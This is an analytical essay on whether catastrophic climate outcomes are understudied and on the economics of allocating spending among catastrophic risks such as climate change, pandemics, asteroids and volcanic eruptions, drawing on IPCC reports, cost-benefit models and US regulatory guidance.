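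### How often each level of warming comes up

Climate science is well funded and has many researchers, but they may not be studying the most important possibilities. In 2021, Florian Jehn, Luke Kemp and three colleagues counted every temperature written in the form "3°C" in the IPCC's fifth assessment and later special reports. They compared the counts with estimates by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, up from a little over 410 at the time. The last column of the table adds Hausfather's newer estimates for current policies.

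| Warming | Share of temperature mentions | Eventual chance at 700 parts per million | Chance by 2100 under current policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | just over 10% | about 67% | a little under 50% |
| 6°C or more | under 1% | 10% | far below 3% |

With the newer estimates, the mismatch at 3°C is smaller but still large. The mismatch at 6°C mostly disappears for this century, though not necessarily for later ones.

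The imbalance has grown over time. Jehn and colleagues (2022) found in *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* that the first four assessments gave roughly equal space to warming above and below 2°C. In the sixth, only 14 per cent of temperature mentions were above 2°C. The true share is probably even lower, because many of those mentions concern something else, such as local warming in the Arctic. In the samples they checked, only 10 to 40 per cent of mentions above 4°C referred to a change in the global average. Yet Hausfather's range for current policies implies a chance of more than 95 per cent that warming will pass 2°C by 2100.

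Jehn and colleagues think the Paris Agreement is the likely reason that the worst outcomes of climate change are little studied. The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, and governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. Scientists may also avoid extreme scenarios because opponents have often accused them of alarmism.

Counting temperatures is a crude way to measure research, since a report can mention 1.5°C many times because it is the official target. John Halstead, who has written at length on whether climate change threatens humanity's survival, objects that most studies of climate damage already examine more than 4°C of warming. These studies use RCP8.5, a scenario in which coal use grows fivefold by 2100. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie support this objection in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022),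 where they report that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, make up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate damage.

Research can cover extreme warming without examining its worst consequences. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, does consider very high temperatures, but it usually estimates only the size of the harvest. Few researchers have tried to work out whether governments would then ban food exports or hungry countries would go to war.

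### "Climate Endgame"

*Climate Endgame*, a widely reported article by Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), argues that scientists should study how warming might kill a large part of humanity or even cause extinction. It cites a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9 per cent) had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of wider crises such as famine and war. The review supports their case better than the temperature counts do, and it is more independent, since Kemp helped to produce those counts.

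"Climate Endgame" defines its terms more strictly than most writing on the subject. A global catastrophe would kill at least 25 per cent of the world's population and severely disrupt systems such as the food supply, and a "decimation" would kill at least 10 per cent. The paper acknowledges that these thresholds are partly arbitrary. It defines "extreme climate change" as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, which is close to the central estimate for current policies.

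Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to think a catastrophe is possible:

- Climate change contributed to the fall of some past societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Several smaller problems, such as crop failures and financial losses, could combine until whole systems fail.
- A hotter world might be unable to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war.

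In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. By about 2070, an estimated 2 billion people could live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, compared with 30 million today, nearly all in the Sahara or on the Gulf coast.

Their research agenda begins with the climate itself, including ice sheets and other parts that might change abruptly and permanently. Researchers would then study how warming could cause mass death through famine, extreme weather, war and disease. They would also examine which societies are fragile and how one crisis leads to another, for example by simulating a food shortage with computer models built to explain the 2008 financial crisis. Finally, an "integrated catastrophe assessment" would consider these results alongside other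 dangers, including large volcanic eruptions.

Governments could use the results to agree on a treaty that tightens their commitments if warning signs of abrupt change appear. The results could also help them judge whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which might prevent some disasters but would cause rapid warming if it suddenly stopped. Tim Lenton, one of the article's co-authors, has pointed out that the research might be reassuring, because it could rule out some of the worst possibilities.

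### Lower emissions and the remaining tail risk

Burgess and colleagues agree that catastrophic scenarios deserve study, but they think Kemp and colleagues rely on unrealistically high emissions. The estimate of 2 billion people living in extreme heat uses SSP3-7.0, a scenario with no climate policy and heavy use of coal until 2100. In a more plausible high-emissions scenario, warming would very likely be between 2.1 and 3.5°C. In economic studies, that much warming causes damage equal to roughly 2 to 15 per cent of the world's output in 2100, and average incomes in most countries still more than double.

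Climate modellers have since adopted this view of emissions. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios that modelling groups will use for the IPCC's next assessment. They call the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

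| Scenario | Warming by 2100 | 5 to 95% range | Chance of passing 4°C by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old highest (SSP5-8.5) | 4.6°C | 3.5 to 6.2°C | – |
| New highest (policies rolled back) | 3.3°C | 2.6 to 4.4°C | about 60% |
| Current policies continue | 2.9°C | 2.2 to 3.9°C | about 25% |

Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. This explains only part of the gap between the warming projected under RCP8.5 and under current policies. The rest, about 1°C, exists because RCP8.5 was never a likely future. Its designers chose it from near the top of the range of scenarios without climate policy, but many researchers later treated it as "business as usual".

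The estimated risk depends as much on the end date as on the scenario. Under current policies, the chance of passing 4°C is about 3 per cent by 2100 but 25 per cent by 2150, because the planet keeps warming as long as net emissions continue. Damage at a given temperature may also be worse than scientists once thought. Hausfather and colleagues note that the IPCC has raised its assessment of the risk at each level of warming, so lower emissions do not prevent every severe outcome that older studies predicted.

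The new scenarios also leave out much of what worries Kemp and colleagues. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume that warming does not disrupt the economies that produce the emissions, and acknowledge that this matters most when warming is high. They also set the future effect of volcanoes at its average since 1850, so no simulation includes another eruption the size of Tambora's. Both choices make the effect of emissions on the climate easier to see, but researchers who want to study several disasters at once will have to add the missing ones separately. The scenarios have no probabilities, so researchers cannot use them to determine how likely a catastrophe is.

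### Whether talk of catastrophe does harm

Newspapers reported "Climate Endgame" under alarming headlines. One mentioned the risk of human extinction, and another included the complaint that people were "not freaking out enough". According to Climate Matters' *Climate Endgame*, other researchers then criticised the paper as too gloomy, although it was mainly a call for research.

Burgess and colleagues warn that fear of a catastrophe can lead to cruel or reckless policies. Predictions of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which helped cause a farming and economic crisis. These cases are a good reason to examine drastic policies carefully, but a weaker reason to oppose research,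 which might have shown sooner that the population forecasts were wrong.

The letter also suggests that talk of catastrophe harms young people. In an international survey, 45 per cent said that thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives, and 40 per cent were hesitant to have children. But the survey did not separate the effect of exaggerated claims from that of heatwaves, floods or accurate news. Kemp and colleagues respond to the related worry that fear paralyses people by citing reviews of many experiments. These reviews disagree about whether hopeful or frightening messages work better.

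A third group of critics wanted citizens to have more say in how societies respond. Kemp and colleagues replied that they had already proposed letting the public deliberate on the results of catastrophe research, rather than leaving decisions to experts.

### Work since 2022

Kemp and colleagues continued the argument about neglect in their reply to Burgess and colleagues. They wrote that counting scenarios was a poor substitute for assessing catastrophes, because a scenario specifies only emissions, and objected that most modelling stopped in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues now ask modelling groups to continue every scenario to 2150 and a few to 2500. Most of the new simulations will also calculate how forests, soils and oceans respond to warming, instead of using a fixed amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so feedbacks that add carbon can make the results hotter. The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*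 from WCRP, the programme that coordinates the models, cautions that warming could still pass 4°C by 2100.

Work on the social side has progressed less. Kemp and colleagues had asked for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, and Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (2024) made a similar appeal. But the only special report in the IPCC's current programme is about cities. The outline of its next physical science report includes a chapter on abrupt changes and unlikely events with severe effects, but that chapter will cover the climate system rather than famine or war. In The Strategist's *High-impact climate risks, low-probability?* (2025), a security analyst complained that governments plan for the best case on climate, though they would never do so for a nuclear crisis.

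### Whether climate change gets too much effort

Ord and Halstead both take climate change seriously but consider it less neglected than some other threats. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a super-eruption and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. By those figures, climate change is ten times as large an existential risk as super-eruptions, but climate grants alone are about 3,600 times the US volcano budget, or about 360 times as much money per unit of existential risk. The true imbalance is uncertain because this compares worldwide grants with one American programme, and most climate money aims to prevent ordinary harm rather than extinction.

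Others judge the effort by how much is needed. The UN Environment Programme calculates that emissions must fall 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035 to limit the overshoot of 1.5°C as far as possible. Countries' new pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent, a quarter to a third of the cut needed. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the agency now calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable" after decades of insufficient action. This is consistent with Ord and Halstead, because climate change can receive far more money than other risks and still too little.

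Kemp and colleagues reject ranking climate change as a separate risk because it could make many other disasters worse. The combined effect could be large even if each link is weak. Suppose other dangers have a 6 per cent chance of causing extinction this century, the median estimate in the specialist survey that Coleman and colleagues cite. If warming raised that chance by just a twentieth, the total would be 6.3 per cent. That increase of 3 in 1,000 is three times Ord's figure for climate change itself.

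Nobody has measured that 5 per cent, and Halstead doubts that warming has much influence on the most dangerous conflicts, such as one between the United States and China. Indirect effects could also lower the risk, since a crisis might lead countries to cooperate. Even if warming does make other risks worse, cutting emissions may not be the best way to reduce them. If warming makes pandemics 5 per cent more dangerous, ending all warming would remove only about a twentieth of the pandemic risk, whereas better vaccines could also reduce the rest.

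The two sides disagree more about total spending than about research. Burgess and colleagues accept that unlikely global catastrophes need study, and Ord recommends more research on the effects of very high warming.

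## When unequal spending is justified

Under the equal-marginal-return rule, a large difference between two hazards' budgets is a mistake only if moving money from one to the other would reduce total harm. Several good reasons can justify such a difference, but each has limits.

### Where more money buys little safety

Spending on large eruptions can be justified even though nobody can prevent them, because it can reduce the harm they cause. Suppose a magnitude 7 eruption would kill one American in 10,000, mostly through food shortages. At $11.6 million per death, the loss would be about $380 billion, or an average of $640 million a year. Doubling the US volcano budget of $37.5 million would then be worthwhile if it prevented 6 per cent of those deaths.

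The death rate is a guess, and the extra money would have to pay for food planning, since more seismometers would not prevent a famine. Still, the fact that extra spending does little to reduce a risk justifies a small budget only after people have looked hard for measures that work, and few people have done so for neglected hazards.

A risk may also need less money because earlier spending has already removed most of it. By Ord's estimates, asteroid searches have removed 95 per cent of the risk of a 1-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth in the next century. Finding all the remaining asteroids of that size could remove only the last 5 per cent, so a low budget for them would now be reasonable, however terrible an impact would be. This reasoning does not apply to 140-metre asteroids, because astronomers had not yet found most of them in 2019.

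It also fails where protection wears out. At the 6 per cent annual wear that Healy and Malhotra assumed, a flood defence loses almost half its value in ten years. Trained staff leave and stockpiled vaccines expire, so a country that was ready for a pandemic a decade ago may not be ready now.

### Other benefits and more certain harms

Some spending on a risk also buys something else of value. If a solar farm costs $100 million and its electricity is worth $98 million to the owner, the climate benefit costs $2 million, and only that amount should be compared with a volcano or asteroid budget. Much climate finance is like this, so the size of the total does not prove that climate change receives too much money.

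The same reasoning does not justify neglecting work that no customer will pay for, such as research on how extreme warming might lead to famine or war. It also does not justify subsidizing something people would have bought anyway, because the subsidy then adds no safety.

People may also put near-certain harms ahead of speculative ones. Malaria is certain to kill people next year, and donors know that treatment and prevention work. Suppose one programme will certainly save 100 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a million. Both save 100 people on average, but someone may prefer the first without miscalculating, because they distrust the 1 in 10,000 estimate or think that people who are dying now have a stronger claim to help.

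This preference is harder to defend if the second programme would save far more people on average. It also depends on distinguishing speculative dangers from rare ones. Magnitude 7 eruptions are rare but not speculative, because their frequency is fairly well known, even though their death toll is not.

### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project is worth funding if its benefit exceeds its cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this rule can fail when projects are large enough to change a whole society's consumption. Each project leaves people with less to spend, so paying for the next one is a greater sacrifice.

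In their simplest example, two future catastrophes will each certainly halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, now and later. Welfare in each period is –1 divided by consumption, so a given loss reduces welfare more when people are poorer, and a total closer to zero is better.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
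| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | –5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | –4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | –4.73 |

Each project passes the test on its own, because society would give up to 40 per cent of consumption to avert one catastrophe. But after averting one, it would give up only 33 per cent of what remains to avert the other, which is less than the cost. The best choice is therefore to avert one and accept the other.

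The example also gives a reason to spend more. Society would give up 33 per cent of consumption to avert a catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40 per cent if there were a second. The second danger would leave people poorer later, which makes protecting their remaining consumption more valuable.

For catastrophes that strike at random and can recur, Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert a catastrophe, and τ the share it would actually have to give up. The parameter η sets how quickly an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer. At η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The benefit B and cost K of averting each catastrophe, in terms of welfare, are

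B = 1/(1 − w)^(η−1) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − τ)^(η−1) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s).

Benefits add while costs multiply, so many projects that are each worthwhile can be too expensive together. Suppose η is 2 and there are three catastrophes, one large and two smaller. Averting the large one is worth 50 per cent of consumption and costs 33 per cent, so the benefit B is 1 and the cost K is 0.5. Averting either of the smaller ones is worth 37.5 per cent and costs 20 per cent, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25.

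| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Large | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 / 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Large and one smaller | 2.6 / 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 2.2 / 1.5625 | 1.41 |

Averting the large catastrophe passes a cost-benefit test on its own, and it is the best choice if society can avert only one, but the best plan overall leaves it out. A government that started with the most valuable project and then added others would never find this plan. In general, it has to compare every combination of projects, and there are 128 combinations for seven catastrophes.

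Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven dangers, using figures they call rough. With η at 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η at 4, it should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods and a climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A climate catastrophe is rare in their figures but very severe, so it matters more when η is high. They regard η as a policymaker's choice with no single correct value, so the rule cannot settle whether climate change deserves priority.

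Projects as cheap as volcano monitoring hardly affect anyone's consumption, but large projects could still raise the ratio of benefit to cost that small ones need to be worthwhile. If society averted the five dangers chosen at η = 2, a small additional project would need a benefit of about 1.45 times its cost, as measured before the large projects went ahead. No government has averted those five dangers, so the required ratio is still close to 1. It would also be the same for every small project, so it cannot justify funding asteroid searches ahead of volcano monitoring.

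### When the expected loss is infinite

All these calculations require a finite expected loss. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", published in 2009, gives conditions under which the expected loss is infinite. He was writing about climate change, but the theorem applies to any hazard with a sufficiently large tail risk.

Let C be future consumption as a share of today's. The value of guaranteeing people a little more consumption in the future is the average, over all possible outcomes, of

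1/C^η.

Suppose η is 2 and a disaster might halve consumption any number of times. After *n* halvings, extra consumption is worth 4ⁿ times as much as it is today. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, the terms in the average value of extra consumption shrink in proportion to 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, and their sum is finite. If each is half as likely, the terms grow in proportion to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum is infinite. Economists say the second distribution has a fat tail, because the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly to offset how bad they are.

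Weitzman argued that limited evidence can produce a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes have a higher probability than they would in a normal distribution. Scientists have to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and a finite amount of data can never rule out much wider variation than they expect. Taken literally, his theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption in the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He noted that assuming a limit on the worst possible loss makes the value of that guarantee finite, but the value then depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set.

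William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption could never fall by more than ten halvings, for instance, the sum above would stop after ten terms. Nordhaus also doubted that society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid a vanishingly small chance of ruin. And governments can respond as they learn more about the climate, so a catastrophe would occur only if they also failed to act.

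Nordhaus's reply removes the infinite loss, but the result is still sensitive to extreme outcomes. Martin and Pindyck's model has a similar weakness. With their figures for the seven dangers, the expected loss is finite when η is 4 but infinite when η is 4.5. The theorem is therefore a good reason to study the worst outcomes and to distrust precise estimates of their cost. It gives little reason to favour climate change over other hazards, because pandemics and eruptions may also have fat tails, and infinite losses cannot be ranked by size.

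*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) disagrees with people who want governments to replace cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risks with the precautionary principle, which in most versions means acting aggressively against extreme threats even when their probability is unknown. Officials who decline to estimate a probability still have to choose a policy, and their choice implies a judgement about how likely the danger is. Phillips-Robins would keep the numerical analysis but require a written justification alongside it, especially when a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. This is sensible, although the probability implied by a policy may be no better than a guess.

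### Very small probabilities

A government may ignore a danger because an expert report puts its probability at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(event | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

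Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is still about one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

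A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff, for example, get the dose wrong for about 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give. The result depends just as much on the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is much harder to estimate.

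An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by far more. The objection that a mistake could equally mean the danger is smaller than the report claims is true of ordinary probabilities, but not of one this small. Another objection is that doubt can never disappear because no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can reduce it. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the second term falls to one in a billion.

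The correction is small for asteroids. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Ord's estimate for 1-kilometre asteroids is mistaken, and that the risk in that case is 1 in 6,000, as in an average century. The overall probability then rises from 1 in 120,000 to about 1 in 101,000. The probability of a magnitude 7 eruption is already 1 in 6, so a small chance of error makes almost no difference. The formula matters most for dangers that experts have dismissed as practically impossible. Even then, it may be better to pay for an independent check than for protection.

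### The ordinary case for spending more

Philosophers who want governments to do more about catastrophes often appeal to the huge number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and that voters would not accept such sacrifices. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

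They consider a set of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence, costing up to $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then has four steps:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
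2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves an average of 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

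The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar and acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than they give. Under their other cautious assumptions, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. They estimate the total risk at roughly 1.85 per cent per decade, so the measures would have to remove about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the measures would have to remove a third.

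Treating the measures as a single package also hides which ones are worth buying. AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk, but about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley separately argue for the pandemic measures without relying on unprecedented disasters, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance each year, the average loss is $160 billion a year, and measures costing $30 billion a year would need to prevent about 19 per cent of it to break even.

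This is the stronger case because it relies on a disaster that has happened. But Shulman and Thornley think a 20 per cent reduction in the risk would be easy to achieve, which is doubtful because the usual measures of preparedness did not predict how well countries coped with COVID-19.

Martin and Pindyck's objection to assessing projects one at a time matters little here, since $40 billion a year is only a little over 0.1 per cent of American output. A more practical objection is that a project can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of a limited budget. The test also leaves out the value people place on humanity's survival beyond their own safety. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund that separately, for example by building refuges to help civilisation recover, up to the amount people now alive are willing to pay. They do not assess asteroids or volcanoes, so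 their conclusion that the United States spends too little on catastrophes does not show how to divide money between those two.

### What US guidance required

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. Phillips-Robins (2022) complained that no published assessment of this kind had tried to value pandemic mitigation, and proposed adding guidance on catastrophic and existential risks. While OMB was revising its rules, the legal research group LawAI (2023) asked it to make clear that a regulation's important effects include catastrophic threats, even very unlikely ones.

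The final version, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), told agencies not to leave out an effect just because its size was highly uncertain, though it urged particular care with highly speculative effects. For regulations with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, it told agencies to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes where feasible. A worst-case estimate alone was not enough, because it does not show how likely the worst case is.

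OMB also dropped its earlier presumption of risk neutrality, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). A risk-neutral analyst treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. The change left agencies freer to give extra weight to the chance of a very large loss. In some cases they could also count effects on foreigners living abroad, which matters for disasters that cross borders.

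These requirements no longer apply. On 31 January 2025, the White House issued the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which told OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). The 2003 version also calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty in the most expensive regulations, so agencies still have some reason to consider unlikely outcomes.

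The change does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's argument, because their cautious calculation already uses a 7 per cent discount rate, the higher of the two standard rates under the 2003 rules. It also has little direct effect on asteroid or volcano budgets, because the circular covers regulations, while Congress sets spending on telescopes and observatories. Neither version of the circular required Congress to compare one hazard with another.
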